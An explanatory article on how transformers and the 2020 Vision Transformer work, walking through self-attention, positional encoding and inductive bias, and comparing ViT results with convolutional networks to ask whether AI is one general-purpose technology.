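# The Vision Transformer and the question of whether AI is one general-purpose technology

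## Transformers, and four meanings of "general-purpose"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets by reducing the function's errors on examples. A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence, and computes for each item a list of numbers that also depends on the other items. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It is now the core of the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and their rivals. In 2020 a group at Google replaced the words with small squares cut from photographs and changed little else. Their network, the Vision Transformer, matched or beat the specialised image networks of the time when trained on enough data. Engineers have since applied the design to sound,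 video, proteins and robots.

Some people take this history as evidence that AI is one general-purpose technology. Others reply that "AI" is a marketing label for products with little in common. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "general-purpose" means. The term can mean at least four things here, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a transformer computes.

### Tokens

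A transformer operates on tokens. A token is one unit of the input sequence, represented as a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector). In text, the units are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" is split into "em" and "powers". The model looks up the vector for each token in a learned table.

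Images are usually cut into square patches. A patch 16 pixels on a side, with three colour values per pixel, holds 768 numbers, and multiplying them by a learned matrix gives the token's vector. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 such tokens. From here on, the network performs the same operations whether a vector came from a word or an image patch. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, concludes that a transformer applies to any kind of data, or modality, that someone can turn into tokens, whereas earlier practice used separate architectures for images, sequences and sets. However, this generality begins only after the conversion to tokens, because engineers still decide separately for each modality how to cut up the data, such as an image or a sound recording.

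### Self-attention

Information passes between tokens in a step called self-attention. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, known as the token's query, key and value. To update a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). Each dot product is a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

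Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key.

Turner's example is the sentence "herbivores eat plants". Here each word is one token, and the numbers are invented. Let d = 4, so √d = 2, and let the query of "eat" be (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query of "eat" | Divided by √d | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| herbivores | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
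| eat | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 4) |
| plants | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

The new vector for "eat" is 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (2, 2), or about (3.15, 0.85). It is mostly the value of "herbivores", with a smaller share from "plants". The same calculation is repeated for the other two tokens, using their own queries. Three tokens therefore require nine scores, and 196 image patches require 38,416. Doubling the length of a sequence quadruples the number of scores, which is the method's main computational burden.

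The division by √d keeps the softmax from becoming too extreme. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and so standard deviation √d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so typical scores would be around 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores gives one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Small changes in the scores then barely affect the softmax's output, which slows training because training works by making small changes and following the improvement. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1.

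One set of attention weights per token is restrictive, since processing a verb may require one kind of information from its subject and another from its object. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The network joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix.

### The transformer block

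A transformer block has two parts. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, using the same weights for every token. In the 2017 model, this network expanded each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative values to zero, and reduced the result back to 512 numbers.

Two further devices make it possible to train many blocks in a stack. A residual connection adds the output of each half to its input, so that each half computes a correction to the vector and does not have to rebuild it. Normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, which stops the numbers from growing as they pass through the stack. In the arrangement now common, a block turns the tokens x into new tokens in two steps:

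x ← x + Attention(Normalise(x))

x ← x + FeedForward(Normalise(x))

The 2017 model had six such blocks for reading the source sentence and six slightly larger ones for writing the translation. The smallest original Vision Transformer had twelve blocks.

Engineers have since changed parts of the 2017 model, such as moving normalisation from after each half of the block to before it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports an 87% improvement from this change in one pair of very small networks. The overall design has been harder to improve. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 proposed modifications in language models of 1.2 billion weights, holding data and training method fixed. Only two gains remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and one of those two designs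 failed to train at 3 billion weights. Replacing softmax with a different function lowered average accuracy by 16 percentage points.

Image models have kept the plan too, though not every refinement carries over from language. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) added five years of such refinements to the Vision Transformer and found most of them useful. But one type of feed-forward network, standard in language models, slightly lowered accuracy, from 84.2% to 83.7%, when combined with a scaling device common in image models. So text and image models share the design of the block, but its components are only roughly the same.

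### Order and position

The calculation in the worked example did not use word order. Changing the sentence to "plants eat herbivores" gives the query of "eat" the same three keys, and therefore the same three weights and the same output, (3.15, 0.85), so the output does not show which one eats the other.

This holds for a stack of any depth. Each score depends only on the contents of two tokens, so reordering the tokens rearranges the table of scores without changing any entry. Softmax and averaging then give the same outputs in the new order. The feed-forward network handles each token separately, so it preserves that order, and the same argument applies to the next block. Permuting the input therefore permutes the output in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) states this result as a theorem,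 with the corollary that such a network cannot solve any task in which word order changes the answer.

The remedy is to add information about position to each token. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the network adds (1, 0, 0, 0) to the key of whichever token comes first. The output for "eat" becomes about (3.60, 0.40) in "herbivores eat plants" and (2.81, 1.19) in "plants eat herbivores", and later blocks can use the difference. Vaswani and colleagues gave each token a vector of sines and cosines of its position, at many frequencies, which was added to the token's own vector. They also tried learning the position vectors in training, which worked about equally well. The Vision Transformer uses learned vectors and numbers its patches in a single line, so at the start of training it has no information that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

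The theorem does not apply to models that generate text using masked attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask treats positions differently, so it carries some information about order. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained small masked transformers without position vectors on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, and most of them exceeded 90% accuracy. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors are similar, and later layers can use this similarity to recover each token's approximate position. The original Vision Transformer has no mask, so it cannot get position information this way.

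### Convolution and inductive bias

Before 2020, the standard design for processing images was the convolutional network. It slides a small filter, such as a 3-by-3 grid of weights, across the image. At each location, it multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixel values beneath them and adds the products. A filter with suitable weights gives a high output wherever there is a vertical edge, for example, and later layers combine such outputs to detect corners, textures and eventually objects.

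This operation has two assumptions about images built into it. The first is locality, which means that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another only after several layers. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the picture shifts the output by the same amount (except at the edges). This happens because the same filter applies everywhere, and it lets a network that has learned to detect an eye in one corner detect it in any other. Together, the assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights. The filter needs nine for each colour channel, whatever the size of the picture, whereas a layer with a separate weight from every point of a 224 by 224 grid to every other point would need about 2.5 billion.

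Researchers call assumptions of this kind inductive biases. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias as something that leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another, independently of the observed data. The convolutional bias suits photographs because nearby pixels tend to be related and the same kinds of pattern appear all over an image. A network needs fewer examples when its bias fits the data, but a bias that does not fit can rule out the best solution.

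Self-attention makes neither assumption. Any patch can exchange information with any other in the first block, and the network has to learn from examples that neighbours usually matter most. It can learn this, because, as Turner points out, attention becomes a convolution if the attention weights depend only on the distance between two tokens. A transformer may therefore learn what is built into a convolutional network, though it generally needs more data to do so. The transformer still has an assumption built in, since it applies one rule to every pair of tokens. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) lists its built-in symmetry as permutation, and that of a convolutional network as translation. The transformer's assumption is much weaker, which is one reason the design is so easy to apply to other kinds of data.

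The usual way to supply the extra data is pretraining, or training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular job. The model is often adapted by fine-tuning, a second, shorter round of training on a smaller, specific dataset. In the Vision Transformer paper, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) pretrained on up to 303 million labelled images. To fine-tune, they replaced the final layer with a new one that had an output for each category of the new task, then continued training.

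### Four claims in one phrase

The transformer's spread soon led people to wider conclusions. The 2021 Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* introduced the term "foundation model" for a broadly trained model that others adapt to many tasks. It listed similar transformer methods in text, images, speech, protein sequences and several other fields, and took them as a sign of a possible future with a single set of tools for all types of data. In Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, Atlas Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, attributed the transformer's popularity to its "potential to become universal", but warned against assuming that it would be the final model. Such views can easily lead to the conclusion that AI as a whole is one technology, with one trajectory and perhaps one set of rules. Whether that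 conclusion is sound depends on which of four claims the evidence supports.

The weakest meaning is architecture reuse, in which the same network design works for several modalities but a separate model is trained for each. The Vision Transformer is an example. Its "Base" and "Large" versions copy their dimensions from BERT, a Google language model, including the number of blocks and attention heads. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their weights on images and took none from BERT. A shared design doesn't show whether weights trained on sentences are of any use for photographs.

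Cross-modal transfer occurs when what a model learns from one kind of data helps it with another. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) tested for this directly. It took GPT-2, a language model trained on text, froze its attention and feed-forward weights, and retrained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and the normalisation settings. On tasks that included image classification and predicting how proteins fold, the result performed about as well as a transformer trained from scratch. Later work disputes how much of this is due to the language training. Even if that training did help, the experiment produced a separate adapted copy of GPT-2 for each task, with its own input and output layers, rather than one model that handles text, images and proteins together.

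In a joint model, one set of trained weights handles several modalities. *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) presented an early example in the same month as the transformer paper, and seven of the transformer paper's eight authors worked on both. A single network translated between languages, transcribed speech, captioned and classified images, and parsed sentences. It was not a pure transformer, since it mixed attention with convolutions and with a "mixture of experts", a layer that sends each input through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It also had separate components for taking in text, images and sound. When the researchers removed attention from a version trained only to classify images, its accuracy stayed at 67%. A model can therefore be joint without having a uniform design, and vice versa.

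The Kaiser model also fell well short of the best specialised systems, scoring 86% against 95% on a standard image test. A network that performs eight tasks moderately well might never be used outside research. In the economists' sense, a general-purpose technology spreads across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. Whether AI qualifies depends on its costs, its adoption and what other industries build with it, and the number of modalities that one set of weights can process does not settle any of these. A general-purpose technology also does not need a common design. Electric power spread through factories and homes in motors, lamps and radios that worked on different principles.

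## The Vision Transformer experiment of 2020

Researchers had applied self-attention to images for several years before the Vision Transformer, often with good results, but in 2020 the best image classifiers were still convolutional networks. The main obstacle was that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of inputs, and a photograph has far more pixels than a sentence has words.

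### Attention on images before the Vision Transformer

Several of the transformer's inventors made one of the earliest attempts to apply it to images. In *Image Transformer*, Parmar, Vaswani and colleagues (2018) trained a network to generate pictures one colour value at a time, using the values it had already generated. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 positions. The researchers judged attention over all of them impractical, so they limited each position's attention to a block of nearby positions. Larger blocks gave better predictions. The work did not address classification.

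In *Stand-Alone Self-Attention in Vision Models*, Ramachandran, Parmar and colleagues (2019) applied self-attention to image classification. They started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer member of the standard family of convolutional networks, and replaced every filter wider than one pixel with self-attention over a small neighbourhood, typically 7 by 7. They tested it mainly on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The attention version classified 77.6% of the test photographs correctly, against 76.9% for the original, and needed 12% fewer arithmetic operations. It still ran more slowly, because the available chips had no optimised routines for this kind of attention. The best mixtures used convolution in the early layers and attention in the later ones. The researchers argued that attention has difficulty learning to detect edges because a single pixel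 carries little information and closely resembles its neighbours. *Scaling Local Self-Attention for Parameter Efficient Visual Backbones* (2021) points out that these models also trailed the best convolutional classifiers of the time.

*On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2019), from Lausanne, was the closest forerunner. It merged each 2-by-2 square of pixels into one token and let every token attend to every other. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, its best network matched an 18-layer ResNet at 93.8% accuracy but used nearly six times the arithmetic. That network's attention weights depended only on the relative positions of two tokens, so it worked much like a convolution. A version whose weights also depended on the tokens' contents, as they do in a language model, reached only 87.1%. A CIFAR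 picture gives 256 tokens under this scheme, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would give 12,544, and full attention required too much computation for larger images.

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used the code of GPT-2, a language model, to predict pixels one after another. They calculated that not even one layer would fit on a graphics processor with full-size pictures, so they reduced each picture to between 32 and 64 pixels on a side and to 512 colours. Their largest model, known as image GPT, had 6.8 billion weights. A simple linear classifier using its internal vectors reached 72.0% on ImageNet. A convolutional network with 375 million weights, which had also learned without labels, reached 76.5% in a similar test.

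Dosovitskiy and colleagues argued that attention-only models had progressed slowly because they used specialised attention patterns, which ran badly on existing chips. Their own network kept ordinary attention between all tokens, for which fast code already existed. It used fewer tokens by making each one cover more of the image.

### From a photograph to a category

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the Vision Transformer as 150,528 numbers. The network cuts these into 196 patches of 768 numbers each and multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix, a step called linear projection. In ViT-Base, the smallest version, the resulting vectors also have 768 entries, so the matrix contains 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. The match is a coincidence, since ViT-Base takes its vector length from the smaller BERT model. In ViT-Large, the vectors have 1,024 entries.

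The network next places one extra vector, the "class token", in front of the 196 patch vectors. Its starting value is the same for every image, and it picks up information from the patches through self-attention. The network adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens and sends them all through its stack of transformer blocks. After the last block, it passes only the class token to a classifier, which gives a score for every category. Training adjusts the projection matrix, the class token, the position vectors and the blocks together to raise the score of the correct category.

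ViT-Base has 12 blocks and 86 million weights, ViT-Large has 24 blocks and 307 million, and ViT-Huge has 32 blocks and 632 million. A name such as ViT-H/14 gives the size of the network (Huge) and the width of its patches in pixels (14).

### One token per patch or one per pixel

An attention head computes 196², or 38,416, scores for an image split into 196 patches, but it would compute 50,176², or about 2.5 billion, if each pixel were a token. Each patch replaces 256 pixels, so using patches shrinks the table of scores by a factor of 256², or 65,536. ViT-Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 blocks, so it has 144 of these tables. At two bytes per score, storing them all for one photograph would take about 11 megabytes with patches and 725 gigabytes with pixels. The rest of the network processes each token separately, so patches reduce its computation only by a factor of 256.

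Larger patches do reduce accuracy somewhat. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of weights, but after both had trained on the same 303 million images, ViT-B/32 scored 80.7% on ImageNet and ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, scored 84.2%. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to single pixels, using small pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy rose from 83.7% with 2-by-2 patches to 86.4% with single pixels. However, when they held the number of tokens fixed by shrinking the picture along with the patches, single pixels from a tiny picture gave worse results than any of the larger patches from more detailed pictures.

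In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used every one of the 50,176 pixels in a standard photograph as a token. To do this, they replaced the transformer's self-attention with Mamba, a design whose computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than its square. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches to 84.6% with single pixels, and most of the gain came from the first step, down to 8-pixel patches. With ordinary transformers, they stopped at 4,096 tokens because of the computation required. These experiments suggest that patches are a compromise due to limited computing power. A transformer can learn from individual pixels, the most general form of the idea, but for photographs of normal size this has required too much computation to be practical.

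### What came from BERT, and what is particular to images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues set out to apply a standard transformer to images "with the fewest possible modifications". Besides the dimensions of the Base and Large models, they borrowed several things from BERT:

- the class token, which BERT uses to represent a whole passage of text
- the sequence of pretraining on a large dataset and then fine-tuning with a new final layer
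- for one side experiment, the exercise of hiding parts of the input and training the network to predict them.

The class token turned out to be optional. The group could average the patch vectors instead, as ResNets do, and get about the same accuracy. Their first attempt at averaging had very poor accuracy, but only because it needed a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights).

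The researchers built the two-dimensional structure of images into the method by hand in two places. First, they cut each image into patches, which group pixels that are close together both horizontally and vertically. Second, they adjusted the position vectors for fine-tuning on larger images than the network saw in pretraining, which often improves accuracy. An image of 384 by 384 pixels has 24 × 24 = 576 patches, but the network has learned only 196 patch positions. The researchers therefore arranged the learned position vectors in their original 14-by-14 grid and interpolated between neighbours to fill a 24-by-24 grid. A language model doesn't need these two-dimensional steps because a sentence is a one-dimensional sequence.

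The patches bring in more of convolution's assumptions than this short list suggests. One matrix projects every patch, so until the position vector is added, the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much it matters that patches group neighbouring pixels, by swapping pixels around the picture in a fixed pattern before forming the tokens. They concluded that patches impose a stronger assumption of locality than position vectors do. They could remove locality by using single pixels as tokens, but could not yet also remove the sharing of weights between positions.

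### The comparison with the best convolutional networks

The group pretrained its models on three collections of labelled photographs. ImageNet was the smallest. ImageNet-21k, a public superset of ImageNet, has 14 million images in 21,000 categories, and Google's JFT-300M has 303 million images in 18,000. The researchers removed copies of test images from the pretraining data.

The Vision Transformer team compared its largest models with two convolutional systems, both from Google. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pretrained very large ResNets on labelled images and fine-tuned them on more than 20 tasks. Five of the seven people behind BiT also worked on the Vision Transformer, so the group was competing with its own earlier work. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) used EfficientNet, a more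 recent convolutional design. They trained one network on ImageNet, used it to label 300 million unlabelled images, trained a larger network on the result while adding random distortions, and repeated the process.

The table lists accuracy in per cent, then the compute used for pretraining in TPU core-days (one core of a Google TPU chip running for a day). ReaL is a cleaned-up set of labels for the ImageNet test images, and VTAB is a suite of 19 varied tasks with only 1,000 training examples each.

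| Test | ViT-H/14, JFT-300M | ViT-L/16, JFT-300M | ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k | BiT, JFT-300M | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.55 | 87.76 | 85.30 | 87.54 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet with ReaL labels | 90.72 | 90.54 | 88.62 | 90.54 | 90.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.55 | 93.90 | 93.25 | 93.51 | – |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 97.56 | 97.32 | 94.67 | 96.62 | – |
| VTAB | 77.63 | 76.28 | 72.72 | 76.29 | – |
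| TPU core-days | 2,500 | 680 | 230 | 9,900 | 12,300 |

ViT-H/14 had the highest score in every row, but some of its leads were very small, such as 0.15 percentage points over Noisy Student on ImageNet. The group averaged three fine-tuning runs and reported how much they varied, but all three started from the same pretrained network, so the reported variation doesn't include differences that would come from repeating the pretraining.

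The comparison between ViT-L/16 and BiT is more closely matched, since both learned from JFT-300M with its labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that ViT-L/16 did better on all tasks, but by their own figures the two tied on the ReaL labels and were level on VTAB. The clearer difference was in training compute, which was about 15 times lower for the transformer. The group acknowledged that the architecture may not explain all of this difference, because the length of training, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and other settings also affect compute.

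### How much data the transformer needed

To test whether convolution's built-in assumptions matter most when examples are scarce, the group pretrained the same models on each of the three collections. These are the accuracies on ImageNet after fine-tuning, at a lower resolution than in the main comparison:

| Pretraining data | Number of images | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
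| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than the BiT ResNets. With the larger datasets, the transformers overtook the ResNets. The extra data helped large models most. Going from 14 million to 303 million images raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 by only 0.2 points, but that of ViT-H/14 by 2.9.

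The three collections differ in their categories and photographs as well as in size, so the group also drew random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M. They used the same training settings throughout, without the extra regularisation (measures against memorising the training examples) that they had tuned for the smaller collections in the first test. To save computing, they froze each model instead of fine-tuning it, and fitted a linear classifier to its output vectors using a few labelled images per category.

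On this test the ranking reversed as the training data grew. ViT-B/32 runs slightly faster than ResNet-50, so the comparison between them is fair. The transformer was much worse after training on 9 million images and better after 90 million or more. The same happened with a larger pair, ViT-L/16 and a 152-layer ResNet of double width. The transformers overfitted on the small subsets, meaning they learned peculiarities of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. ResNets overfitted less, but their accuracy levelled off sooner as the data grew.

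### Accuracy for a given amount of computing

In its most carefully controlled study, the group pretrained seven ResNets, six Vision Transformers and five hybrids on JFT-300M. A hybrid processes the picture with a ResNet, then feeds the result to a transformer as tokens. Averaged over five datasets, the transformers needed two to four times less computing than the ResNets to reach the same accuracy. This advantage is much smaller than the factor of 15 in the main comparison, but more trustworthy, because all the models had the same data and optimiser and similar training schedules.

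The individual results are less consistent than the average suggests. In the table below, an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, an epoch is one pass through the training data, and "x2" and "x3" mean a ResNet is two or three times the usual width.

| Model | Epochs | Pretraining cost (exaFLOPs) | ImageNet | ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50x2 | 7 | 199 | 82.12 | 87.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7 | 224 | 84.15 | 88.85 |
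| ResNet152x2 | 7 | 563 | 84.97 | 89.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 7 | 783 | 86.30 | 89.43 |
| ViT-L/16 | 14 | 1,567 | 87.12 | 89.99 |
| Hybrid, ResNet-50 with ViT-L/16 | 14 | 1,668 | 87.12 | 89.76 |
| ResNet200x3 | 14 | 3,306 | 87.22 | 90.15 |
| ViT-H/14 | 14 | 4,262 | 88.08 | 90.36 |

On the original ImageNet labels, ViT-L/16 came within 0.1 points of the largest ResNet with less than half the compute. On the cleaned-up labels, the transformers' advantage nearly disappeared among the larger models, and ResNet152x2 beat the 7-epoch ViT-L/16 with less compute. Part of the transformers' lead on ImageNet may therefore come from a better fit to the quirks of the original labels. Their lead was clearest among small models and on some of the smaller datasets. On a test with 102 kinds of flower, for example, ViT-B/32 scored 99.3% and a ResNet-50 that used similar compute scored 94.3%.

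Built-in convolution helped the smaller models but not the largest. A hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 reached 84.9% on ImageNet with 106 exaFLOPs of compute, beating the plain ViT-B/16, which used twice as much. At the largest size, the hybrid and the plain ViT-L/16 had the same accuracy for about the same compute. This surprised the researchers, who had expected convolution to help at any size.

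The researchers also measured how fast their models ran on TPU chips, because counts of arithmetic operations had been a misleading guide to the speed of earlier attention models. Vision Transformers processed images about as fast as comparable ResNets, and the large Vision Transformers used memory more efficiently.

### What the trained network learned about space

After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. The network had learned the grid from the photographs, which probably explains why position vectors designed for two dimensions did not help. In a test with ViT-B/16 and a few labelled images per category, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary numbered positions and 64.0% with two-dimensional ones.

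Without any position vectors, accuracy was still 61.4%. As the previous section explained, such a network cannot distinguish a photograph from the same patches in scrambled order. The layout of the patches therefore added less than three points on this test, and most of the accuracy came from their contents. This makes a good ImageNet score weak evidence that a model understands how a scene is arranged. But VTAB includes some tasks that depend on geometry, such as judging distances, and ViT-H/14 outperformed BiT on that group of tasks too.

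The researchers also measured the average distance in the image between a patch and the patches it drew information from. In the lowest blocks, some attention heads already drew on most of the image, which a convolutional network cannot do in its early layers. Other heads drew mainly on nearby patches. These local heads were less common in hybrids, where a ResNet had already processed the image, so they may serve the same function as early convolutional layers. In deeper blocks, all heads drew on more distant patches. This fits the finding of Ramachandran and colleagues that convolution is most useful in the early layers and attention in the later ones, although the Vision Transformer developed a similar pattern through training.

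### Pretraining without labels

All the results so far depended on labelled images. The language models BERT and GPT instead learn from plain text by predicting missing or upcoming words, and much of their success comes from this self-supervised training. The group tried a version of BERT's method on images. They corrupted half of the patches, usually by replacing them with a learned "mask" vector, and trained ViT-B/16 to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch from a palette of 512.

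After fine-tuning, this model reached 79.9% on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pretraining with labels. Pretraining brought little further improvement after about a tenth of the training run, and pretraining on ImageNet gave similar gains to pretraining on JFT-300M. In 2020, then, the architecture of language models carried over to images nearly unchanged, but their method of learning carried over much less well, and the network still needed millions of labels to reach its best results. Dosovitskiy and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and left other self-supervised methods to future work.

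### Does scale trump inductive bias?

The paper's introduction summarizes its results as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The best evidence for this is the experiment with random subsets, where changing only the amount of data reversed the ranking of the two designs. The hybrids also support the claim, because adding convolution stopped helping once the models were large.

Even so, "trumps" is too strong. The ResNets kept improving as they grew, and the largest one matched a transformer that had used half as much computing. At large scale, the transformer was therefore more efficient than the ResNets and modestly more accurate. A network also has to be large enough to make use of extra data. ViT-B/16 barely improved when its training set grew from 14 million to 303 million images.

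The results also do not suggest that convolution's assumptions about images are wrong, since the transformer learned some of what is built into a convolutional network. After training, its position vectors encoded the layout of the patch grid, and its early blocks contained local attention heads. Dividing the image into patches also built in a form of locality that training could not remove.

The amount of data a transformer needs to overtake a ResNet also depends on how it is trained. In the subset experiment it was between 9 and 90 million images, but the researchers had deliberately left out extra measures against overfitting, the transformer's main weakness. Better training methods soon reduced the need for data. Wang, Yu and colleagues give an accuracy of 81.8% for DeiT-Base, a Vision Transformer the same size as ViT-B/16 and trained on ImageNet alone. That is about 4 points more than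 ViT-B/16 reached with the same data in 2020. It would be more accurate to say that a transformer with enough data can learn what is built into convolution, and that a large one then needs somewhat less computing than a ResNet for the same accuracy.

### Limits of the experiment and later scaling

Every test in the paper was a form of classification, in which the network picks one answer for a whole picture. Many uses of computer vision require more, such as finding each object in a street scene (detection) or assigning every pixel to an object (segmentation). The group named both as challenges for later work.

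The strongest results also depended on JFT-300M, which Google has not released, so outsiders could not reproduce them from scratch. They could check the results with ImageNet-21k. According to the paper, a rented cloud machine with eight TPU cores could pretrain ViT-L/16 on it in about 30 days. That model scored 85.3% on ImageNet, a good result but below both BiT and Noisy Student.

The controlled studies compared transformers with only one family of convolutional networks, ResNets. The ResNet design dates from 2015, though the group used BiT's improved version. EfficientNet appeared only in the main table, and researchers later built stronger convolutional networks.

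Google's researchers then made the models larger. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) described a model with two billion weights that reached 90.45% accuracy on ImageNet, and 84.86% when it had only ten labelled examples per category. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) presented ViT-22B. The largest earlier Vision Transformer of the ordinary kind, in which every token passes through all the weights, had 4 billion. The largest language models of the time had more than 100 billion.

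## Controlled comparisons with convolutional and other networks

In their scaling study, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers needed two to four times less computing than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. But the two kinds of network differed in many ways besides self-attention. Later groups tried to work out how much of the transformers' success is due to attention. They mostly found that a well-designed convolutional network does about as well on images when it gets the same data, computing and care, although the result varies with the task.

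### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison gives both networks the same training data and the same amount of computing. Researchers count computing in arithmetic operations or in hours of chip time, and the two measures can give different results. The networks also need equally good training recipes, which include the optimiser, the number of passes through the data, the random distortions of the training images (augmentation), and the methods used to limit overfitting.

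Training both networks with the same recipe does not guarantee a fair comparison. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, found that keeping a running average of the weights during training reduced overfitting in their larger networks but severely harmed networks with batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets. Researchers should therefore put equal effort into finding settings that suit each design.

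Recent studies often state their controls. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) compares the Vision Transformer with a variant that uses a less computationally demanding form of attention. The two models had the same number of layers and attention heads, patch size, batch size and learning-rate schedule, and the same small convolutional network at the input. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) tests several replacements for full attention that need less computation, giving each about the same number of weights, the same data and the same teacher network. But for outside models such as CLIP, it uses published weights, which other groups had trained in their own ways. Several of the studies below have the same weakness, because training a large comparison model from scratch is expensive.

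### Better training for transformers and ResNets

DeiT is a Vision Transformer that a group at Facebook trained on ImageNet alone. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the architecture of ViT-B/16 and changed only the training, for example by using more augmentation. Training took about three days on one machine with eight graphics processors. With images of 384 by 384 pixels, DeiT reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about 5 points more than the original ViT-B/16 at the same resolution.

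Touvron and colleagues improved the model further by distillation, in which a network also learns to reproduce the answers of a trained "teacher". They added a distillation token beside the class token. Training pushed the class token's output towards the true label and the distillation token's output towards the teacher's answer, with equal weight on each. Their best distilled model reached 85.2% accuracy. In a comparison of teachers, a transformer with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional network with only 80.0% produced a student with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues thought that the student had probably picked up some of convolution's inductive bias from the teacher's answers. So even without convolutional layers, a transformer trained on ImageNet may benefit from convolution's assumptions.

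Better training also helped ResNets. *Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a 200-layer ResNet that scored 79.0% on ImageNet. New training methods raised this to 82.2%, and two small design changes already in common use raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for about three quarters of the gain. The training methods also depended on one another. Extending training from 90 to 350 epochs at first lowered accuracy by half a point because the network overfitted, and it helped only when combined with methods that reduce overfitting.

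Bello and colleagues compared their networks mainly with EfficientNet. Their result undermines ImageNet comparisons between a newly tuned transformer and a ResNet's old published score. It does not explain the transformer's advantage in the 2020 scaling study, where the ResNets were trained on the same large dataset and with the same optimiser as the transformers.

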